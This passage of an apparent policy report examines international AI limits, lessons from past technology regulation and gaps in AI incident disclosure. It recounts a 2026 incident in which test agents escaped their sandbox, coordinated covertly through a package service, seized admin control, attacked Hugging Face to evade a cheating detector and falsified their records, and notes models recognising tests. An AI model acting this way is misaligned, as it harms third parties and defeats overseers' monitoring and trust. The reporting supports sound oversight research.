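A mutual limit is easier to keep if each side wants to slow down whenever the other does. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that this may be true of AI development. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

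Suppose the country values a future it leads at 1, extinction at 0 and a future its rival leads at *v*. If neither country rushes, they share power, which is worth the average of 1 and *v*. When the rival holds back, the country should hold back too if

0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 > 0.5 × 1, so *v* > 0.11.

If its rival holds back, a side would be tempted to cheat only if it thought the rival's future was less than about a ninth as good as its own. But if the rival is rushing, rushing is the better choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. As in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether both sides hold back or race depends on what each expects the other to do. Gan's model of two countries assumed that successful cheating was better for a country than mutual restraint, so inspections were needed to make restraint worthwhile.

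Carlsmith does not claim that the real situation is a stag hunt. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would rush ahead whatever the other did. Even in a true stag hunt, each side needs to know that the other is holding back, so a limit needs inspection whether or not the situation is a stag hunt. The more tempted each side is to break the limit, the more intrusive the inspection has to be.

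### What a mutual limit would need

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Inspectors need something they can count, so the draft limits the number of operations in a training run. It would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

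The treaty's ceiling is very low, at a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations above which California's law applies. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the treaty would forbid training a new model on the scale of one already in wide use. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

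Inspectors can't detect operations from outside, so the coalition would count chips. Outside monitored sites, it would ban clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table assumes that each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second and shows why the limit has to be so low.

| H100 chips at a hidden site | Time to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
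|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 160 | 17 hours | 72 days |
| 1,600 | under 2 hours | 7 days |

These times leave out failed runs and experiments, so a real project would take longer. Still, someone with 1,600 hidden chips, worth about $50 million at the same price, could break the limit within weeks. Inspectors would have to find such a site before training began. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to locate existing chips as well as track new ones. Governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections at short notice. Inspectors would have constant physical access to monitored sites until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls for the chips themselves.

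Counting chips would become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> in four years, which 16 chips could perform in nine days. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

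The draft therefore also bans research that would make frontier training more efficient. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative. They expect enforcement to be feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because research ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

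If inspectors caught a country cheating, the other members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then escalate to other ways of disrupting its project. The coalition would restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in existence could give a country that openly broke the treaty a short path to superintelligence. Destroying them would lengthen that path, but would also take away the AI services people already use.

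The draft may already be partly out of date. It restricts training but lets people run existing models, on the assumption that no one has yet trained a model that can do much of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues say that if such a model existed, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would be more invasive. In autumn 2026, Anthropic said its models had met its own threshold for dramatically speeding up research.

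Amodei's waiting period is aimed at this problem, and its length is easy to measure. But checking what a company's staff use a model for requires someone inside the company. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. China and the United States seem much less likely to admit each other's evaluators to their laboratories.

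He expects agreement with China to be easiest on banning narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, harder on testing models before release, and hardest on a speed limit for self-improving AI. The agreements that look most achievable would therefore delay capabilities least. They could still reduce how far safety measures lag behind capabilities for particular risks. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with transparency and building up in stages.

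### The case against relying on an agreement

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals would keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The objection is a strong argument against one country pausing alone for long, but it is weaker against a joint limit, because the two countries could put heavy pressure on anyone else who tried to build frontier models.

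In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China while continuing to deny it advanced chips, but China would have less reason to sign a treaty that left it permanently behind. Scher and colleagues would direct export controls mainly at countries outside the agreement, which would give countries a reason to join.

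A treaty could also make poor standards hard to change. A limit on training computation, for instance, would need frequent revision if methods kept improving. Treaties in other fields have also needed revision, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals tightened its limits several times. The draft lets a small council, at first only the United States and China, change the thresholds quickly. Other countries might reasonably object to rules that two governments can rewrite.

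National action is faster. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government acted with few published rules, which is a poor model for regulation, but it acted within weeks. If leaders agree on the Manchester Compact at the end of 2027, models' time horizons will have grown about tenfold by then at the pace METR most recently estimated. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will still seek that agreement before it introduces its own AI law, although Parliament wants stronger domestic oversight. This order risks leaving Britain with neither an agreement nor a law for some time.

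The speed of a national rule matters less if the rule misses the danger. The American restrictions delayed public release, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about treaties, because states already exist to solve coordination problems between companies. He also warns that an international limit could concentrate power, give an advantage to authoritarian governments or create an "overhang", delayed progress that arrives all at once when the limit ends. A shorter safety lag would have to justify these risks, and measuring the lag in months would not reveal them.

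Agreement may also have to wait for a crisis, as Chatham House argues. The attack on Hugging Face was a small test of this idea. Within about ten weeks it had helped bring about the July statement, Amodei's essay and possibly the Accord, but no binding limit. Perhaps a worse incident would produce one. But a crisis leaves little time to design inspections, and by then there would be more chips to find and more efficient ways to use them. This is a good reason to do what the July signers asked for, which was only to build the tools early, even if nobody intends to use them yet.

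### Why nobody can observe the effect

The forecast is that weaker coordination lengthens the lag between AI capabilities and safety measures. Testing this would require at least one period with strong coordination in force, and there has never been one. Coordination has stayed weak since 2023 while capabilities have advanced rapidly, but the pattern would be the same if a treaty made no difference.

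Researchers can study weaker arrangements, for instance by checking whether companies that signed the Seoul pledge improved faster than those that didn't. The result, good or bad, would be weak evidence about a treaty with inspectors and sanctions. Researchers can also model such a treaty, but the results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, as Gan's results for a joint pause showed. The only real cases of governments jointly limiting a dangerous technology come from outside AI.

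## Evidence from other regulated technologies

Governments have regulated cars, chemicals, medicines and aircraft long enough for researchers to study what happened after the rules changed. Some rules clearly helped bring safer technology into use. Others held back useful products or achieved less than legislators expected.

### Vehicle emission limits

In 1970 the United States set emission limits that no existing car could meet. By the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than 1970 models. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90 percent from their 1971 level by 1976. The law set limits in grams per mile and let the companies decide how to meet them. Lee Iacocca, then a senior Ford executive, warned that the law could do irreparable damage to the American economy.

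Carmakers first tried to adjust their existing engines, but the emissions limits eventually pushed them to adopt the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Almost all of them fitted converters for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in 1975, and three-way converters, which also treat nitrogen oxides, followed around 1980. Honda met the interim 1975 limits with a redesigned engine instead, which it could not have done if the law had prescribed converters.

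The deadlines slipped repeatedly. Time reported in 1973 that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had given the industry an extra year and set interim standards. Congress granted longer delays in 1977.

| Pollutant | First deadline (model year) | Final deadline (model year) | Change to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 1980 | None |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981 | None |
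| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | 1981 | Loosened from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile |

Despite these delays, today's cars are 99 percent cleaner than those of 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026). The predicted economic disaster did not happen. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that the new equipment was costly but that emission rules had only a minor effect on total car sales.

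*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) tested whether the rules caused the inventions. It collected 2,098 US patents on emission control, applied for between 1970 and 1998, and compared the number of patents with the cost that the rules added to each car, which it used as a measure of strictness. It also controlled for patents on cars in general, in case the industry was inventing more of everything.

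Higher compliance costs were associated with more emission-control patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the time of the two most demanding laws. The association was stronger in the earlier period, when the required cuts were larger. It became weakly negative in 1978–81, after Congress had postponed the deadlines, and companies applied for fewer than fifty patents a year until the late 1980s.

This timing suggests that strict rules encouraged invention and that delays discouraged it. But there were no unregulated carmakers for comparison, and compliance cost is an awkward measure of strictness because a good invention lowers it. Patenting may also have fallen because the industry had already worked out the three-way converter by the mid-1970s and mainly needed to perfect it.

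The same companies responded very differently to a rule on crash protection. In 1970 the federal car safety agency required automatic protection for people in front seats by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. General Motors offered them as an option, sold only about 10,000 between 1974 and 1976, and then stopped offering them. Airbags returned in the late 1980s, when carmakers saw that customers had become more willing to pay for safety.

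David Gerard and Lester Lave argued that carmakers had a better chance of wearing down the safety agency than the EPA, because the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines while the EPA needed an act of Congress for any long delay. In *Innovation and Technology Policy*, Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) argue that this earlier explanation neglects the engineering, because turning a working prototype into a reliable system that suppliers and carmakers can produce together takes much more work. Both explanations are plausible, and a study of two rules can't distinguish between them.

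Patents on car safety rose in the 1970s, even though few drivers got airbags. A rule can therefore speed up invention without protecting anyone sooner. This is a reason to be careful about measuring AI safety progress by counting safety papers or new alignment methods, because they protect nobody until developers use them.

Regulators also struggled to tell whether carmakers were unable to comply or merely unwilling. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that the EPA held hearings on this question between 1972 and 1975, while a legal settlement barred the companies from sharing research on emission controls. The settlement left officials short of information, but there was a good reason for it, since the government had accused the carmakers of colluding to hold those controls back. AI companies that ask for permission to coordinate on safety may deserve it, but this case is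 a good argument for having an outsider present when they do.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the closest test of whether an international agreement can speed up safer technology. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and sprays. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, then agreed to a complete ban in amendments of 1990 and 1992. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it.

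*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) examines whether the Montreal Protocol caused more research on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Dugoua counted how many US patents and scientific articles mentioned each year the 14 chemicals that experts considered the best substitutes. She compared them with 28 hazardous air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but are unrelated to ozone depletion. Patents and articles on the two groups had followed similar trends before 1987, when the treaty was signed.

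Before the treaty, an average of 5.4 patents a year mentioned each substitute. Between 1988 and 1992, the number was about 21 a year higher than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 percent. The increase for articles was roughly 500 percent.

Those figures count a patent once for every substitute it mentions, and about 40 percent of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 chemicals as a single group and compared them with a weighted mix of pollutants whose history before the treaty matched theirs. This method puts the increase at about 135 percent for patents and about 180 percent for articles. These lower figures are still large, and they are safer to quote.

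Some historians and journalists argue that the treaty succeeded because industry already had substitutes. Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, identified the leading alternative in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. But before companies could use the substitutes, they still had to test them for toxicity, learn to make them cheaply and redesign equipment to suit them. Manufacturers had dropped much of this work around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

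Patents rose gradually after governments signed, and the increase became statistically significant in 1989. This suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions, which they would probably have rushed to patent immediately. Dugoua also found that patents increased about as much for substitutes not used in consumer appliances, so consumer pressure was probably not the main cause.

The estimates include the effects of later amendments and of the national laws that implemented the treaty, so they show what a treaty can do when governments keep tightening it. A signature alone might have achieved much less. The estimates also measure the treaty's effect on research rather than on protection. CFC use fell by more than 80 percent within a decade, but some of that drop came from recycling and more efficient use.

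Earlier national rules had no visible effect on research into CFC substitutes. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but patents on the 14 substitutes stayed flat. Manufacturers could switch to pumps and roll-on deodorants, so they had no need to develop new chemicals. This suggests that AI laws that mostly require what leading developers already do will not produce much new safety research, even if they are worth having for other reasons.

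The Montreal Protocol is a hopeful but imperfect model for AI. Governments took 13 years to agree on the treaty after chemists first warned about CFCs in 1974, which was longer than industry then took to make most of the cuts. Banning CFCs also created a market for substitutes, because people still wanted refrigerators. A limit on training more capable AI models would not create a similar market for alignment research, so governments would have to require or pay for that research separately.

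### The 1962 drug law

Strict rules can also keep useful products from people. A 1962 law requires American drug companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe before they can sell it. The law also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over how companies test drugs on people, and removed a 180-day limit on the agency's reviews.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many there would have been without the law, he assumed that companies want a certain total number of drugs on the market, *N*\*, which depends on the demand for medicines and doctors' services. Each year they close a fixed share *k* of the gap between that number and the drugs already developed, *N*:

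new drugs this year = *k*(*N*\* − *N*).

Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. He projected the equation forward and got about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies actually introduced.

That estimate depends on the equation's prediction that, without the law, the number of new drugs a year would have recovered from an earlier fall. It had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. If it had stayed at 27, the law would explain a loss of about 11 a year instead of 25. Peltzman also had only 15 years of data to fit the equation.

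However, a comparison with Britain suggests that the law had a substantial effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Something specific to the United States had probably changed, and the law is the obvious candidate.

Peltzman concluded that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. But his estimate leaves out any effect on drug safety, so it can't show whether the law was worthwhile overall.

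Later research suggests that some of the harm came from a fixable flaw. In *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, Hemphill and Sampat (2025) explain that the required trials used up much of a drug's patent term. A company that received a 17-year patent in 1970 and finished its trials in 1975 had 12 years left to sell the drug without competition. Drug companies blamed the lost time for the fall in new products. In 1984 Congress let them recover part of it, a way to reduce the financial penalty for testing without weakening the tests.

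Hurrying the reviews also led to safety problems. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes research by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues on drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline. These drugs were three times as likely to leave the market later as drugs approved at other times, and two to seven times as likely to receive the most serious type of safety warning. The researchers found no sign that the drugs were riskier to begin with. The exact ratio for withdrawals is uncertain because few drugs are ever withdrawn, but the finding suggests that an AI law giving testers a fixed number of days to approve a model could lead to similar problems.

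A law that delays new products slows capabilities, which can help safety measures catch up. But some of the delayed products may be safety measures themselves, such as a less toxic drug or an AI model that finds software flaws before attackers do.

### Drivers who offset safer cars

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman argued that federal safety rules had not reduced road deaths because people drove less carefully in safer cars. Engineers had estimated that deaths would be about 20 percent higher without the equipment the rules required, such as seat belts and padded dashboards. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict the death rate without the rules and found that the actual rate was no lower. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians had died, as one would expect if drivers were taking more risks.

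Later work has not supported an offset this large. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states with and without a seat belt law in the same year, which Peltzman could not do with a national trend. The comparison was possible because states introduced the laws at different times. Cohen and Einav found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, with no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and other people outside the car.

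Peltzman's general idea remains useful even if he overestimated the effect. AI developers may also move faster when safety measures improve. They do in Gan's race model, although most of the benefit remains. Regulators should expect some offsetting and check for it, particularly where the extra risk falls on outsiders, but offsetting is a poor reason to reject safety rules altogether.

### How aviation learned from accidents

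Aviation's safety record improved over decades as investigators studied crashes and near misses and shared what they learned. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

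The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the aviation regulator. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that is reported promptly, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

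International standards spread these lessons. The International Civil Aviation Organization, created by a 1944 treaty and now a United Nations agency, sets standards for matters such as pilot licences and aircraft safety. Under its rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The organisation has little power to punish a country, but the United States and the European Union restrict flights by airlines from countries with poor oversight. As in the Montreal Protocol, access to a large market gives governments a reason to comply.

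Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that the worldwide risk of death for airline passengers fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. This 39-fold reduction means the risk halved about every nine years.

It is hard to say how much of aviation's safety improvement came from reporting and shared standards. Aircraft also got better engines, warning systems and flight simulators over the same period, and no comparable group of airlines operated without the rules. Aviation is therefore good evidence that a dangerous technology can become very safe under strict regulation, but weaker evidence about which rules helped.

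### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Rules advanced safety technology most clearly when regulators could measure the result, companies expected to be penalized for falling short, and a few firms could do the work. Experience in aviation suggests that time to learn from accidents also matters. Frontier AI has few developers but only partly meets the other conditions.

**A measurable target.** An inspector can measure a car's emissions in grams per mile. The nearest equivalents in AI test how long experts need to get past a safeguard or whether a model can break into a realistic network. Loss of control has no comparable measure. Even a precise target can fail if the product behaves differently during the test. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers had found the problem by measuring emissions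 on the road. AI models now often recognise tests without anyone programming them to, so regulators would also need evidence from models in ordinary use.

The successful rules carried a credible penalty. A carmaker could not legally sell new cars that missed the emission limits, and a country outside the Montreal Protocol risked losing trade. The fines under California's SB 53 are trivial by comparison. The EU's AI rules are closer to the successful cases because the maximum fine rises with turnover and the Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model. A penalty also needs a standard that companies cannot change themselves. An AI developer can loosen its own framework under SB 53, whereas carmakers had to persuade the EPA or Congress to relax their limits.

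Only a handful of companies train frontier models, regulators know who they are, and they appear able to comply with rules. This seems to be the most promising feature of AI for regulation, but it may not last, since open models can match closed ones within months on some dangerous abilities.

Companies must also be able to comply, and that requirement is harder to meet. Chemists had known about the main CFC substitutes for decades, so the treaty pushed companies to finish developing them. AI developers are in a similar position on security and misuse filters. Known methods work, but companies could spend much more on them, so a demanding standard could do a lot of good. For alignment, no method is yet known to work on much more capable systems, and a deadline might only produce one that passes the test without aligning the system.

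**Time to learn from accidents.** The car emission limits took 11 years to come fully into force, and carmakers had time to meet them because cars did not change much from year to year. AI models change faster, so if a regulator gave AI companies a one-year extension like the one carmakers got in 1973, the models it was written for would probably be out of date before it ended. Aviation could learn from crashes because even the worst one left the rest of the industry intact. That may not be true of an AI catastrophe, so most of the lessons would have to come from near misses.

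AI companies have had many near misses but have much less reason than pilots to report them in detail. A company that expects a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI has a motive to say as little as possible. A neutral body could run a confidential system that collects reports from AI staff and warns other developers, while leaving prosecutors free to pursue serious harm and deliberate violations. Governments could set up such a system now, without a scientific breakthrough or a treaty.

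## What outsiders cannot see, and how it distorts the evidence

Most evidence about AI safety comes from documents developers write, tests they permit and incidents they disclose. A new rule can change what outsiders see as well as what companies do, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

### What developers keep private

The most important gap concerns models that a company uses but has not released. An unreleased model mainly drove the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI describes the model as a research model used by only a few of its staff and never meant for release.

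Outsiders also know little about how much companies spend on safety or how many people work on it. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. This change doesn't show whether OpenAI's total safety effort shrank or grew.

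Failed tests are hard to find because companies choose which results to publish and how much to explain. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company reporting that outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons above some threshold. Companies almost never publish the test procedure or the reason for the threshold. The paper also cites a 2025 index that gave developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, and such overlap can inflate scores.

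Incidents inside a company may never become public, and only the company can see how its safeguards perform with real users. Outsiders can attack a released model's filters, but that doesn't show how many dangerous requests get through in a normal week.

California's SB 53 makes some of this visible, though often only to officials.

| Private information | What SB 53 requires | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
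| Internal use of unreleased models | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | State officials |
| Safety spending and staffing | No figures | Nobody outside the company |
| Failed tests | A summary of assessments and results for each new model | The public |
| Incidents | Reports, under a narrow definition | State officials, with yearly totals for the public from 2027 |
| Performance of safeguards in use | No regular figures | Nobody outside the company |

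Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice report serious incidents to the AI Office. They also send it every update to their safety frameworks, as Zhu notes.

### What came out about the Hugging Face break-in, and when

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves they got in. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. They got around both limits through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's own technical report.

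| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory, and around this time a team notices disallowed access | Nothing |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to agents using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Nothing |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory | Nothing |
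| 8–13 July | Agents get out again and break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Staff do not yet suspect OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face reports an intrusion |
| 20 July | Staff find evidence linking the agents to the intrusion | No change |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents were responsible | Who did it |

Hugging Face was the first to disclose that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the system carrying out the attack from end to end. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company did not know which model was behind it, or whether the attackers had used a hosted model or a downloaded one. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet, the public might have waited longer for an explanation.

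OpenAI itself did not understand what was happening. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board in early July, although other staff had seen it. Disclosure laws can make a company report only what it has noticed and understood.

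On 26 August OpenAI published its report, and METR published a separate one with Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that one or two agents were involved.

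METR also corrected the account of the agents' motive. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, so they did not need to steal answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, because they thought it might detect from their records that they had cheated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned that check on. Some agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts. A company that believed the agents only wanted answers might have secured the answers and left its monitoring records exposed.

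METR could not have established this from public information, but its access had limits:

- OpenAI set the dates under investigation, which left out the events of May and the later attack on its own systems.
- The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response was outside the agreed scope.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing else important without the report saying so.
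- METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.
- The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and six days on site, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Agents running that model had taken part in the attack.

METR began its investigation with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, and METR substantially revised its findings. A shorter investigation would probably have produced a confident but poorer account.

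Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt the company gave the agents. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. METR thinks the cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

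About a month after the reports came out, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it gave no specific reasons. The company did not link the dismissals to METR.

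The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation but not in writing, that it fired him over the way he communicated with METR. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking to the press and say they acted within their jobs and the norms of the time. They add that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation while it was under way.

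Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good legal reasons not to publish the details. But an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong has a reason to tell evaluators less. The researchers say former colleagues have become afraid to speak, which is plausible, though the researchers are not neutral. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That did not happen, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors.

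### Why reports can rise while harm falls

Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year and 30 percent become public, producing 30 reports. A disclosure law then takes effect, and companies become more careful, so only 80 incidents happen the next year. But 60 percent of those become public, producing 48 reports. Reports have risen by 60 percent even though incidents have fallen by 20 percent, and a critic could cite the rise as proof that the law failed.

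The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the detection rate. Because the law doubled that rate to 60 percent, reports would fall below 30 only if incidents fell below 50. Fear of lawsuits could have the opposite effect, making safety appear to improve while incidents rise. If it cut the detection rate from 30 to 20 percent, 120 incidents would produce only 24 reports.

Researchers can estimate what share of incidents a company detects if two groups look for incidents independently. Say a company logs 48 incidents and an outside monitor finds 20, of which 12 are also in the company's log. The company caught 12 of the monitor's 20, or 60 percent, so its 48 incidents suggest a true total of 48 ÷ 0.6 = 80. The estimated total will be too low if both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous incidents, such as a break-in at another company.

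METR used a related check to estimate how much its own evidence was missing, which few studies of AI incidents can do. It picked 100 random messages from the agents' board and looked for the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity.

### What silent companies do to an average

Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index answered its survey. Suppose four of those five reported following some safety practice. That is 80 percent of the companies that answered, but the share of all nine could be as low as 44 percent (4 of 9) if none of the four that didn't answer follow it, or as high as 89 percent (8 of 9) if they all do.

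The institute's grades can't safely narrow that range. All four silent companies received a D− or failed, but their silence may have lowered their grades, so using the grades to fill the gap could count the silence twice.

A law requiring every company to report whether it follows a safety practice could make the practice appear to decline when it hasn't. If five of nine companies reported before the law and four of them followed the practice, the published share would be 80 percent. If two of the other four companies had also followed it all along, the share would fall to 67 percent once all nine reported, without any company changing what it did. Researchers can avoid this error by tracking the same five companies before and after the law, although those five may not be typical.

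### How secrecy distorts the safety lag

Hidden capabilities make the safety lag look shorter than it is, because the public starts counting too late. Hidden safety work makes it look longer. In symbols, if a capability stays secret for *h<sub>c</sub>* months and the safety measure for *h<sub>s</sub>* months, then

public lag = true lag + *h<sub>s</sub>* − *h<sub>c</sub>*.

The table shows how far the two figures can differ in either direction.

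| | Capability exists | Public learns of it | Safety measure ready | Public learns of it | True lag | Public lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret capability | January | June | August | August | 7 months | 2 months |
| Secret safety work | January | February | March | August | 2 months | 6 months |

At OpenAI, agents had found a way onto the internet by 26 May, but the public did not learn of the danger until 21 July. Anyone who dated the capability from the announcement would have dated it eight weeks too late. At METR's latest estimated pace, models' time horizons grow by about 40 percent in eight weeks.

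The end of a lag is just as easy to misdate. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the routes that agents had used to take over Artifactory, and it restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way out, so a record that counted the fixes as an adequate safety measure would already have been wrong.

Outsiders also miss safety work. Before the dismissals, Balesni was coordinating a private effort to get several companies to preserve their ability to monitor AI models' reasoning. If the companies had agreed, the protection could have existed well before anyone announced it. Companies may also keep quiet about a new security measure so that attackers can't plan around it. The public lag is therefore a poor guide to whether the true lag is longer or shorter, unless someone with inside access can date both events.

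### Why companies keep secrets

Some secrecy protects the public. OpenAI's agents had exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory, and publishing the details before its maker fixed them would have helped other attackers. Publishing test questions about biological weapons would also help attackers. A test can also lose its value if developers train models on the published questions.

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from its models' reasoning, citing intellectual property, and removed details of how it had trained the main model. A rival could learn from both the reasoning and the training details. Staff and customers have a claim to privacy, and lawyers may warn that a candid report will be used in a lawsuit.

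These reasons justify keeping many details from the public, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding them from a vetted auditor who works on site under a confidentiality agreement. They also hardly apply to simple facts, such as how many people work on safety or how many times an agent escaped from a test.

### Outside auditors

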